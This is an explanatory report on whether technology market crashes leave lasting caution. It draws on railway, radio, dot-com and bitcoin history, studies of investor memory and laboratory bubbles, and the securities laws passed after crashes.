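# Do technology market crashes leave lasting caution, or only clear the way for the next boom?

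## Four technology booms and how they ended

A technology boom is a period when investors put large sums into a new technology and its share prices rise far faster than its earnings. Many booms end in a crash, a large and fast fall in prices that usually brings a collapse in new funding. Britain had such a boom in railways in the 1840s, and the United States had one in radio in the 1920s and another in internet companies in the late 1990s. Cryptocurrencies boomed and crashed three times between 2013 and 2022. After each crash, people said that investors, firms and governments had learned their lesson. The shares of artificial intelligence companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, so whether such lessons last is again a practical question.

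By market convention, a fall of 10 percent or more from a recent high is a correction, which may or may not turn into a crash. "Bubble" is harder to define. In this report it means a boom in which prices rose higher than reasonably expected profits could support. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the usual formula for the price at a given time, $P_t = F_t + B_t$. The fundamental part, $F_t$, is the value today of future profits, and the bubble part, $B_t$, is what buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price. Nobody can observe $F_t$, and for a young technology with few profits, a wide range of estimates is defensible.

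*Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch, identifies bubbles by observable signs. It covers 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never set off a speculative episode, and calls a rise and fall in prices a bubble if a recognisable story about the technology drew in many novice investors. The label matters because losses caused by foolishness leave something to learn and perhaps something to regulate, while a reasonable bet that went wrong may offer no lesson.

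### British railways in the 1840s

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of line. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament, because its promoters needed the power to force landowners to sell. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, measures the excitement by the mileage Parliament approved, which rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 by 1850.

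The way companies sold shares fed the boom. Subscribers usually paid only about a tenth of a share's face value at the start, according to a book on the early railways from the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a British free-market think tank. Someone who had paid £5 for a £50 share doubled their money if the price rose by £5. The other £45 came due later in instalments, or "calls", as construction bills had to be paid. Prices therefore peaked long before spending did. Railway shares doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to the history site *Railway Mania*. The index that Odlyzko uses then fell 64 percent, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849, and a separate index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) gives almost the same result. Investment kept rising until 1847, when it reached £44 million,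 or 7.3 percent of the British economy. Odlyzko (2022) estimates in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that the boom took in about £160 million in all.

Fraud contributed to the collapse, but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that the main cause was that the new lines cost too much and earned too little. His figures allow a rough calculation of the returns. Promoters said a mile of line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, with 40 percent going to running expenses. That would leave £1,200, a return of 6 percent. A typical new mile actually cost £30,000 or more and brought in perhaps £1,300, half of which went to running the trains. That gives a return of about 2 percent, less than the 3 percent that government bonds had paid in 1845.

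Odlyzko thinks the 1840s railway boom was a bubble, since investors could have worked out by mid-1846 that the lines as a group would disappoint. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* reaches the opposite conclusion. In every week of its sample, differences in dividends, growth and risk explain the differences in share prices, and railways look no different from other companies. That is good evidence that investors priced railways by the same rules as other companies, but it doesn't show whether the growth they expected was achievable. Campbell and Turner add that women and clergymen, often stereotyped as naive investors, put in only 1.2 percent of the capital, while merchants put in about 31 percent. However, their list for 1846 covers only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, so it omits the small buyers at the peak. Investors also had an encouraging precedent, since a railway boom in the 1830s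 had rewarded those who held on, as Odlyzko told Harford (2025) in *Are bubbles good, actually?*

Railway shares recovered slowly and unevenly. Great Western shares fell from £69 in January 1850, close to the bottom of the market, to £48.75 in December 1868, while Midland shares rose from £44.75 to £112.50 over the same period. Another railway boom and crash in the 1860s accounts for some of the weakness. The Brontë sisters had put savings into the York & North Midland, whose shares fell from around £119 in June 1845 to £14.90 in April 1850. The shares were worth £27.50 when the line joined a larger company in 1854.

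### American radio in the 1920s

The leading radio share of the 1920s was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made sets, held the key patents and ran broadcasts. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, an RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Newspapers at the time printed lower prices for 1929 because RCA had split each share into five that March. Global Financial Data's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties* records a fall from $114.75 to $2.50 for the new shares. By either measure, the loss was 97 or 98 percent. At the peak, buyers paid 72 times a year's earnings, and InternetNews' *More Lessons Of History* dates the share's return to its old price to 1966, 37 years later. Smaller firms did worse. Kolster Radio, a maker of sets, rose from $10 to $95 a share between 1927 and 1929 and was bankrupt in 1930.

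Radio accounted for much of the rise in RCA's shares, but its part in their fall is much harder to judge. The whole New York market nearly doubled in the eighteen months from March 1928, according to the SEC Historical Society, while RCA rose fivefold. The Dow Jones index of large American companies then lost 89 percent between 1929 and 1932, so a dollar in the Dow shrank to 11 cents and a dollar in RCA to two or three. Radio investors did worse than others, but most of them would have faced ruin anyway. Many had bought on margin, with borrowed money, and when lenders wanted it back, brokers dumped shares of every kind. Investors and lawmakers were then responding to a general crash and a depression, so radio is good evidence of how prices behave and which firms survive, but weak evidence that a technology crash by itself makes people careful.

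### Internet companies, 1995 to 2002

By convention, the internet boom began on 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. The Nasdaq index, which includes most American technology shares, closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and closed at 1,185 on 23 September 2002, a fall of 77 percent that erased $4.4 trillion in market value, by Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures. The index passed its old high in 2015, or in January 2018 after adjusting for inflation.

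Goldfarb and Kirsch tell the story through eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000 the stock market valued it at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than the Toys "R" Us chain, although eToys had taken in only as much in all of 1999 as its rival took in a day, $30 million. The company deliberately sold at a loss because it expected the fastest-growing company to dominate the market. It needed new investors every few months, and when they stopped coming, its shares fell from $86 to 9 cents. The shop closed in March 2001.

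Much of the real money went into physical networks. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States cost something like $100 billion, but he reckons the railway boom was more than ten times as large relative to the economy of its time. Goldfarb and Kirsch say only "several times". The two comparisons may well measure different things, but in both the railway boom was far larger relative to the economy.

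### Cryptocurrencies since 2013

Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, dates from 2009. It is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns what. A bitcoin gives its owner no claim on anyone's profits, so the $F$ in the formula above is little more than a guess about future demand.

Bitcoin's price rose from about $13 at the start of 2013 to about $1,150 late that year, then fell through 2014 to below $200 in January 2015, after the failure of Mt. Gox, the exchange that had handled most bitcoin trading. In 2017 it rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 while start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling their own new tokens to the public, and by December 2018 it was near $3,200. The third boom took it from about $5,000 in March 2020 to about $69,000 in November 2021. In 2022 the Terra token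 system failed, then the exchange FTX, and bitcoin sank below $16,000. Venture capital funds had been putting roughly $30 billion a year into the industry. Each time, the price regained its old high within about three years. It climbed a fourth time, to about $126,000 in October 2025, then fell by around a third over the next seven weeks.

| Boom | Money put in | Rise | Fall | Back to old high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
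| British railways | About £160 million; £44 million in 1847 alone (7.3% of GDP) | Doubled, 1843 to 1845 | 64%, July 1845 to October 1849 | Several large lines no higher in 1868 than in 1850 |
| American radio (RCA) | No comparable total | 13-fold, January 1926 to September 1929 | 97–98% by 1932 | 1966 |
| Internet (Nasdaq) | About $100 billion on American long-distance fibre alone | Fivefold, August 1995 to March 2000 | 77% by September 2002 | 2015; after inflation, 2018 |
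| Bitcoin, first fall | No comparable total | Nearly 90-fold in 2013 | Over 80% by January 2015 | Early 2017 |
| Bitcoin, second fall | Billions of dollars in new tokens | About 20-fold in 2017 | 84% by December 2018 | December 2020 |
| Bitcoin, third fall | About $30 billion a year from venture funds | About 14-fold, March 2020 to November 2021 | 77% by November 2022 | March 2024 |

The table makes each boom look better than it was because it tracks the survivors. It includes RCA but not Kolster, which failed. Bitcoin recovered, but many of the tokens that start-ups sold in 2017 never did. The railway prices for the 1850s and 1860s come from large companies that lasted the whole period.

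### The hype cycle

The best-known account of a common pattern in such booms is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995. A trigger such as a striking demonstration attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, then rise gently to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner publishes charts every year that place current technologies along the curve.

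Gartner's hype cycle summarizes the internet's history fairly well but does badly as a general law. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), found inconsistencies in both the model and the way Gartner applied it. Part of the problem is that the curve combines a short burst of excitement with the slow growth of technical maturity, and the two have no common unit. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 on. Of the more than 200 technologies he counted, about fifty appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve in the expected order. Gartner's analysts may drop an entry for editorial reasons, so a disappearance proves little. But *The Economist*, which traced technologies over time in 2024, estimated that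 only about a fifth go from excitement through a trough of gloom to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover.

So a crash does not reliably clear the way for anything. Railways, radio and the internet recovered as technologies, which is partly why people remember their crashes. The curve also has only one peak, whereas bitcoin has had several.

### What would count as lasting caution

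Almost every crash makes people careful for a while, if only because they have less money to invest. In this report, lasting caution means a change in behaviour, law or engineering practice that follows a crash and is still in force after the next boom. Britain's railways illustrate why the change has to outlast the next boom. After the 1840s almost nobody in Britain wanted to buy ordinary railway shares, as Odlyzko notes, and an observer in 1855 could have concluded that investors had learned their lesson. The boom of the 1860s then drew in about as much money as the one before it, much of it through bonds and other securities that looked safer, so investors had stayed cautious about ordinary shares but not about railways.

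It can take a long time to learn whether a crash has left lasting caution. Goldfarb and Kirsch find no major speculative episode on Wall Street between 1929 and the electronics boom of the 1960s, so habits formed in the Depression went untested for about thirty years. Cryptocurrency buyers faced such a test within three years of a crash.

A crash could leave lasting caution in five places. The first is memory, meaning whether people who lived through the crash hold back the next time, and whether anyone who did not live through it listens to them. The second is law, which is easier to assess if investor-protection law and safety rules are kept apart. Investor-protection law covers disclosure, accounts and fraud, and protects buyers of shares or tokens, while safety rules protect the people who use a technology or live near it. The third is engineering practice, meaning the tests and standards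 that engineers keep to whether or not a statute requires them. The fourth is the structure of the industry after a shakeout, when most young firms fail or sell themselves to rivals. Having fewer firms counts as caution only if the survivors take more care. The fifth is what firms spend on preventing harm, both while money is short and once it returns.

When investors become more careful with their own money, the quality of what they fund can suffer. The Institute of Economic Affairs reports that by the late 1850s British railway shareholders had become highly intolerant of extravagant building, and the quality of construction had declined since the Great Western was built in the late 1830s.

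## How long investors remember a crash

In *A Short History of Financial Euphoria* (1990), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith estimated that investors remember a financial disaster for twenty years at most. That is roughly the time it takes for people to stop thinking about it and for a new generation to arrive, convinced that it is cleverer than the last. Forgetting and generational change have different consequences, though Galbraith treated them as a single process. Investors who lost money and have stopped worrying might respond to a reminder, but those who were at school during the crash can only learn from other people's losses.

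### What a crash does to people who lived through it

Americans often say that the generation that grew up in the Great Depression never trusted shares again. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested this with data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which a sample of American households report what they own and owe. People who had lived through poor stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks, and they expected lower returns in future. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did kept a smaller part of their savings in them.

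A crash may make people take fewer risks because it leaves them poorer, but the effect on risk-taking remains when Malmendier and Nagel control for household characteristics, age and survey year. People's lower expectations suggest that much of the change is in their beliefs about shares, although a survey can't fully separate beliefs from willingness to take risks.

Everyone surveyed in a given year faced the same market, so the comparison depends on people of different ages having lived through different markets. In the early 1980s, young adults had seen little except the poor markets of the 1970s, while their parents could also remember the better ones of the 1950s and 1960s. The young avoided shares more than their parents did. By the end of the 1990s, after a long boom, the gap had reversed.

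Malmendier and Nagel boil each person's past down to a weighted average of the yearly stock returns since birth. The weight on the return of $k$ years ago is

$$w_k = \frac{(\text{age}-k)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{\text{age}-1}(\text{age}-j)^{\lambda}}$$

The denominator only makes the weights add up to one. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights decline for years further in the past. At zero, every year of life counts equally. When $\lambda$ is positive, recent years count for more, and a larger value makes the weights decline faster. Malmendier and Nagel estimated $\lambda$ from the survey answers at around 1.5, so the weights fall a little faster than a straight line would.

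The term $\text{age}-k$ is the person's age in the year in question. For someone who is 30 five years after a one-year crash, the numerator is $25^{1.5} = 125$ and the denominator is about 1,890, so the crash year gets a weight of 6.6 percent. For someone who is 60, the numerator is about 408 and the denominator about 10,923, which gives a weight of 3.7 percent. If the market lost 40 percent that year when it would normally have gained 8, the crash has lowered the younger person's average by 3.2 percentage points and the older person's by 1.8.

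The same calculation for other dates gives these weights for the crash year:

| Years since the crash | Aged 25 at the crash | Aged 55 at the crash | Born after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.4% | 0 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0 |

The effect of a crash can fade even if investors forget nothing. In the fraction that gives the crash its weight, the numerator depends on the investor's age at the crash and stays fixed, while the denominator grows with each later year, so the crash becomes a smaller part of a longer life. Younger investors react more strongly at first, but after twenty years young and old react almost equally.

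The effect on behaviour is fairly large. Someone at the 90th percentile of experienced returns was about ten percentage points more likely to own shares than an otherwise similar person at the 10th. But the formula uses the return on the whole stock market, whether or not the person owned any shares. So the result is good evidence about general crashes such as 1929, but only indirect evidence about crashes confined to one technology.

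Other economists had already built models in which investors give too much weight to recent returns. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) object that these models usually have everyone overweighting the last year or two, so they can't explain effects that last decades. In their own model, several generations trade with one another, each having learned from its own lifetime, so prices depend partly on who is in the market. Stefan Nagel and Zhengyang Xu use a simpler model in *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* (2022), with a single typical investor whose memory of past economic growth fades at a constant rate, set at about 1.8 percent a quarter to match survey evidence. At that rate, the weight of a bad quarter halves in a little under ten years, and about a fourth of it is left after Galbraith's twenty. In both models, the influence of a crash fades gradually, with no sudden drop at twenty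 years.

### Young fund managers

If experience makes people careful, a boom should appeal most to professionals who have never seen a crash. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009), Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel tested this idea on American mutual fund managers during the internet boom, using age as a stand-in for experience. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older ones, relative to the benchmark for their type of fund. Younger managers also bought more technology shares after prices rose and sold after they fell, while older managers didn't. Similarly, in 2007, before the financial crisis, inexperienced bond fund managers had about 8.5 percent of their portfolios in the newer and riskier securities built out of loans, compared with 4.5 percent for more experienced managers.

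Age is an imperfect measure of experience because young managers also have careers to build and may have more to gain from a spectacular year. But beginners in laboratory markets chase trends in the same way, which makes it more plausible that inexperience explains the young managers' behavior. Greenwood and Nagel also found that clients moved large sums into the young managers' funds just before the peak, so even where older managers remembered an earlier crash, money was moving to managers who had no such memory.

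### Bubbles in the laboratory

It is hard to tell whether experience brings share prices closer to fundamental value, because nobody can observe the fundamental value of a real share. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams avoided this problem in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988) by having subjects trade an invented share, which paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods and then expired. The traders knew the odds and the number of periods, so they could calculate a share's expected value by multiplying the average dividend by the periods left. In 14 of 22 experiments, prices still rose above that value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders but still occurred.

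Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, asked how many experienced traders it takes to stop a bubble. In the experiment, detailed in their 2003 working paper, six students traded shares over ten two-minute periods. After each period a share paid either 0 or 20 cents with equal odds, so its expected value was 10 cents for each period left, or a dollar at the start. Half the traders began with $2 in cash and six shares and the other half with $6 and two shares, so each portfolio was worth $8. After the same six people had traded in three such markets, the experimenters replaced two or four of them with newcomers, who had been in another room, and ran a fourth market.

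Before reporting the results at a conference, the three economists asked about thirty colleagues to guess them. Nearly all expected bubbles in both versions. The table shows the actual results, scored from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit) for how well prices tracked the true value. Each version had five sessions, with different people in each.

| Session | Two newcomers: first market | Two newcomers: fourth market | Four newcomers: first market | Four newcomers: fourth market |
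|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

When two of the six traders were newcomers, prices in the fourth market were close to the true value in every session but the first. In that session, prices rose as the share's value fell, and the experimenters suspect that some students hadn't understood the market. Newcomers did no measurable harm. The published paper concludes that even a minority of experienced traders substantially reduces bubbles, but the sessions with four newcomers support this less strongly than their scores suggest. Scores for how closely prices tracked the true value rose in four of those five sessions. However, prices in sessions 1 and 2 had tracked it from the start, so there was no bubble to reduce, and prices in sessions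 3 and 4 ended nearly as far off as they began. Only session 5 went from a bad fit to a good one.

There is strong evidence that experience reduces bubbles. FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Huber and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment in large samples, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found much less overpricing the second time people traded. The reason matters a great deal for real markets. In an experiment described in the magazine article *Pop Psychology*, Charles Noussair and two co-authors asked traders before each of four markets what prices they expected. Beginners mostly didn't foresee the crash. Traders who had been through one expected the last market to repeat itself, and they tended to think the peak would come later than it did. They had learned how the previous bubble unfolded rather than what the share was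 worth. Because everyone was now trying to sell before the peak, it came sooner each time, until there was hardly any bubble left.

Knowledge of that kind should be hard to apply when conditions change. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) let traders gain experience until prices settled at the true value, then gave the market much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, and bubbles returned. When new groups traded repeatedly in this harder setting from the start, experience mostly prevented bubbles again, though an occasional one appeared even in the third session. Hussam and colleagues conclude from 28 sessions that experience stops bubbles only if conditions stay much the same. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* reports another experiment, in which large bubbles persisted through three repetitions, even when the experimenters varied how much they told the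 traders about the share's value.

Learning from crashes is harder for real investors than for any of these students. They experience one crash every several years instead of three in an afternoon, and the next boom usually involves a technology they have never priced before, new kinds of security and a fresh supply of cash. Hussam and colleagues deliberately made similar changes in their experiment.

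### The railway boom of the 1860s

A British railway boom peaked in 1845, and the next one collapsed in 1866. That 21-year interval is almost exactly what Galbraith's rule would predict, but investors had not forgotten the earlier boom. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) sums up the mood of 1860: "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways."

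They had good reason. Ordinary railway shares, which get only the profit left after all other claims are met, paid an average dividend of 1.83 percent in 1850, though promoters had talked of 10 percent. By 1858 the average had risen only to 3.06 percent, no better than a government bond. Railway bonds and preference shares, which the company must pay first, returned 5 percent in 1850 and 4.63 percent in 1858, with almost no defaults.

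The bonds were safe because ordinary shareholders would absorb losses before lenders did. Parliament had let railways borrow only about a quarter of their capital and at first expected the rest to come from ordinary shares. Its aim was to make sure the lines got built, and the protection for lenders was mostly a side effect. When the public stopped buying ordinary shares, railway contractors, lawyers and new finance companies supplied the missing capital on paper. A contractor would accept shares that few others wanted as payment for building a line, then borrow against them, so the railway met the rule without much real money behind the shares.

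Official figures show that railway capital grew by about £182 million between 1860 and 1870. Ordinary shares accounted for only £38.5 million of that growth, while preference shares accounted for £91 million. Odlyzko warns that these figures understate the borrowing, because much of the financing was designed to be hidden. Investors who thought they were buying the same safe securities as their parents were buying riskier ones with the same name.

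About £200 million, a fifth of a year's national output, went into Britain's railway network in roughly five years, and the network grew from about 10,000 to 15,000 miles. The finance house Overend, Gurney failed in May 1866, and railway securities crashed again in 1867 when investors discovered how much the big companies had been hiding. Parliament passed new railway accounting laws in 1867 and 1868.

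Experts did no better. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, had been 19 at the peak of the 1840s boom. In *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, Odlyzko (2024) follows what he wrote as the next boom built up. Bagehot noticed something odd and made a serious effort to investigate, but he relied on faulty statistics and overlooked others that *The Economist* had printed. He didn't grasp the size of the boom until just before the crisis. William Newmarch, a bank manager and the leading economic statistician of the day, missed it too. He blamed the crash of 1866 chiefly on the unsound financing of railway companies and their contractors.

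The caution investors kept from the 1840s may even have made things worse. People who bought bonds in the 1860s believed they had avoided the gamble that buyers of ordinary shares in a new railway knowingly take.

### Forgetting or newcomers

Cryptocurrencies are harder to explain with any theory that relies on memory. Bitcoin's four peaks since 2013 came about four years apart. Galbraith gave twenty years only as a maximum, so these short gaps don't strictly refute him. But four years after a crash, the survey formula still gives it most of its original weight, and people who had lost their savings should have been at their most careful.

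The memory of a crash fades partly because new investors arrive. In *Crypto Trading and Bitcoin Prices* (2022), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Raphael Auer and colleagues tracked downloads of crypto trading apps in 95 countries and found that rises in bitcoin's price brought in new users, a large share of them men under 35. If beginners join a market when prices are already high, it will have many investors who have never seen a crash.

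The people who stayed also had less reason to be careful than one might think. Somebody who bought bitcoin at its 2017 peak and held it through the crash had more than tripled the money by the next peak, and so learned to hold on or buy more. The survivors of the 1840s railway boom had no such recovery. Investors seem to remember how a crash turned out as much as the fall itself. But only bitcoin and a few other large tokens recovered this way. Many buyers of the 2017 tokens that never recovered probably left for good, so the buyers who remained for the next boom were disproportionately the ones who had done well.

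Booms can also recur with no change in anyone's memory. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technologies as a network in which progress in one raises the potential market for its neighbours. The rate of change of investment, $z$, depends on supply, $x$, and demand, $y$:

$$\dot{z} = \alpha xy - cz$$

In one model, investment grows when supply meets demand and otherwise shrinks at the rate $c$. The equation has no term for past losses. If money flows in fast enough, the model still produces irregular booms and busts, because supply overshoots, uses up demand, and can't grow again until demand recovers. The pattern resembles the bursts in 6.1 million trades of non-fungible tokens (records of ownership of digital items such as pictures) between 2017 and 2021. Many models can produce bursts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that these markets work this way. But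 because booms can recur in a model without memory, a second boom alone can't prove that investors forgot the losses from the first.

On balance, the evidence favours newcomers over forgetting as an explanation, but neither accounts for the professionals in the internet boom, many of whom understood what was happening. According to textbooks, investors such as hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, should bet against a bubble. But Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found them heavily invested in technology shares. The funds don't appear to have been fooled, because they cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, so they gained from the rise and missed much of the decline. If investors expect to sell before others do, remembering the last crash is a reason to watch for the time to sell,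 but it does nothing to hold prices down.

Hedge funds were part of a wider group of institutions buying technology shares. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, institutions made 63.6 percent of active purchases of these shares between January 1997 and the peak in March 2000. Individuals made the rest, about half of it through mutual funds. When prices began to fall, institutions sold, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before.

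## What laws crashes produce

Newcomers to a boom may know nothing about the last crash and still trade under rules that it left behind. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Banner searched three centuries of English and American law for the events that had prompted such rules. Lawyers were then debating whether computers would change the regulation of share trading, and Banner doubted that they would. In the winter of 1791, speculators ran three express stagecoaches a day between New York and Philadelphia to profit from price differences between the two cities. Later traders were among the first users of the telegraph and the telephone. None of these inventions set off a burst of regulation.

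Falls in share prices have often led lawmakers to consider or pass new regulation. Banner lists six long falls in English share prices during the eighteenth century, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all but one of them, the fall of 1758 to 1762. New York passed the first significant American law on share trading in 1792, after a crash that year, and Congress passed the federal securities acts soon after the crash of 1929. Banner calls this only a general trend, since some sharp falls led to no regulation and some regulation came without a fall. A case he doesn't discuss also fits the trend. According to Hilt's *Wall Street's First Corporate Governance Crisis*, New York passed some of the first laws to protect investors after several Wall Street firms failed amid fraud in 1826.

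Banner's finding about technology concerns only inventions that carry news to traders faster, while this report considers railways and radio as investments. New industries can lead to regulation without a crash. Britain, for example, set up a government railway department in 1840, five years before railway shares peaked.

### From losses to a bill

Banner's explanation starts with a distrust of speculators as old as the share market. Since the 1690s, many people in England and America have believed that share trading is full of deceit and draws money away from useful work. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1791 that ships lay idle while capital went into gambling on stocks. Such beliefs have little effect on the law in a boom, because so many people are making money and don't want limits on trading. When prices fall, people who defended the market turn against it, and proposals that had no chance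 a year earlier can win a majority.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main American law to follow the internet crash, went through these stages in about two years. The legal scholar Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, reconstructs its passage from congressional records. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audited. The accountants had support from both parties in Congress, and Levitt had to settle for a compromise.

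In the autumn of 2001 the energy trader Enron admitted that its accounts were wrong, and it soon went bankrupt. The following April, after a single day of debate, the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill by 334 votes to 90 and rejected a tougher Democratic version by 219 to 202. The stock market then plunged, and in the summer the telephone company WorldCom turned out to have falsified its accounts too. Senators pointed to each day's fall in share prices as a reason to act. The market hit its low on 23 July 2002, when the S&P 500 index of large companies had lost more than a third of its value in a year. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final bill the next day, and President Bush signed it on 30 July. The final law was much closer to the version the House had rejected, and it included Levitt's ban on most consulting by auditors.

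Romano explains this with a theory from political science. A sudden, visible harm, called a focusing event, briefly puts an issue on the political agenda, and people who have been promoting a proposal for years present it as a response to the current problem. The share of Americans who told the pollster Gallup that they had a lot of confidence in big business had also fallen, from 28 percent in June 2001 to 20 percent a year later, the lowest in more than a decade. Romano finds that over the years this confidence rises and falls with share prices.

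A fall in prices doesn't guarantee a new law. In October 1987 American shares had their largest one-day fall yet, and the SEC used the crash to ask for authority over financial derivatives, which it had wanted for decades. Congress refused. Romano notes that the crash did not coincide with a new scandal, but hesitates to make much of this, since a collapse in farm prices had produced a law on futures trading in 1921 without one. She also blames rivalry between congressional committees protecting their own jurisdictions. Another possible reason is that the market regained its old high within two years, so the losses may not have lasted long enough to change many minds.

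### Scandals and new rules in 26 countries

A few famous cases can't show how often this happens. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) searched newspapers, legal records and histories from 26 countries, covering 1800 to 2015. They counted 2,244 corporate scandals, such as false accounts and investment frauds, and 1,081 new rules on accounting and investor protection. INET's *How Well Does Financial Regulation Work?*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the American totals as 230 scandals and 48 rules.

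The three economists then tested whether scandals help to predict rules, and whether rules help to predict scandals. In simplified form, the first test is

$$\Pr(R_{it}=1)=\Lambda\left(\alpha_i+\beta\,\bar{S}_{it}+\gamma\,\bar{R}_{it}+\delta X_{it}\right)$$

Here $R_{it}$ equals 1 if country $i$ adopted a new rule in year $t$. $\bar{S}_{it}$ is the share of the previous three years in which a scandal came to light, and $\bar{R}_{it}$ is the share in which the country adopted a rule. $X_{it}$ is income per head and inflation, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each country, and the function $\Lambda$ turns the sum into a probability. The second test uses the same form to predict scandals.

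The results below compare a country that had such an event in each of the previous three years with one that had none.

| Effect on the chance of | Scandals in the past three years | New rules in the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| A scandal this year | +31% | +12% |
| A new rule this year | +6% | +13% |

The 6 percent is a change in probability, so it is best read as about six percentage points. Countries adopted a rule in roughly one year out of five, so the effect is noticeable but modest. Scandals also help predict further scandals, and rules help predict further rules.

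More surprisingly, Hail and colleagues find that new rules make later scandals more likely. They offer several explanations but can't choose between them. Governments may fail to enforce the rules, managers may move their misconduct to areas the rules don't cover, or the rules may themselves encourage misconduct. The least gloomy explanation is that a rule turns accepted behaviour into an offence, so conduct that would once have gone unnoticed becomes a scandal. American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until Congress outlawed them in 1977, and the SEC brought more than fifty cases in the next twenty years.

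The study has two serious limits as an explanation of crash laws. The link from scandals to rules appears only between the Second World War and 1970, and every law described below falls outside that period. Its disappearance after 1970 may be partly a statistical problem, because scandals became so common in some countries that there were few quiet years for comparison. Between 1970 and 2015, Japan had only eight years without a scandal and Britain only six. The second limit is that the study leaves general financial crises out of its count of scandals. When Hail and colleagues added crises to the equation separately, including stock market crashes, the crises explained nothing further.

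This last result is consistent with the 1987 crash, which produced no law. Crashes seem to influence lawmakers largely through the frauds that come to light when new money stops arriving. But the evidence for even this effect is thin in the data covering many countries and years.

Hail and colleagues found only 13 clear cases of deregulation across all 26 countries. That seems to support the ratchet theory, in which rules made after crises pile up, over the cycle theory, in which the next boom loosens them. But the count covers only substantial loosening or repeal, so it would miss small exemptions and rules that nobody enforces.

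### The British companies and railway acts

Hail and colleagues give the Joint Stock Companies Act 1844, which followed a run of business failures, as an example of a law made after a crisis. The Act made most new companies register with the government and present an audited balance sheet to their shareholders. It did little to restrain railway companies, whose shares peaked a year later, because they got their powers from their own Acts of Parliament. In 1856, before the boom of the 1860s began, Parliament replaced the 1844 Act with a law that left accounts and audits to each company's own rules. Ordinary companies did not need an audit again until 1900.

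Parliament also relaxed its checks on new railways. In the 1830s and early 1840s, promoters had to submit estimates of a line's traffic and signed contracts in which investors promised to pay for at least three quarters of the share capital. Many of the signers couldn't pay, but Odlyzko thinks the requirement still hindered promoters somewhat. Parliament dropped the traffic estimates in 1846 and the contracts in 1858, and from then on required only a deposit of 8 percent of the share capital. Lawyers soon found a way around the deposit too. Most investors still refused to buy ordinary railway shares in 1858, so enthusiasm from the next boom can't have caused that year's change, but the change did make the boom easier to finance.

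After the crashes of 1866 and 1867, *The Times* condemned the "purely fictitious and illusory compliance with Parliamentary regulations" that had ruined innocent investors. But one letter writer argued in the same newspaper that overpriced railways benefited the nation even when they ruined the people who paid for them.

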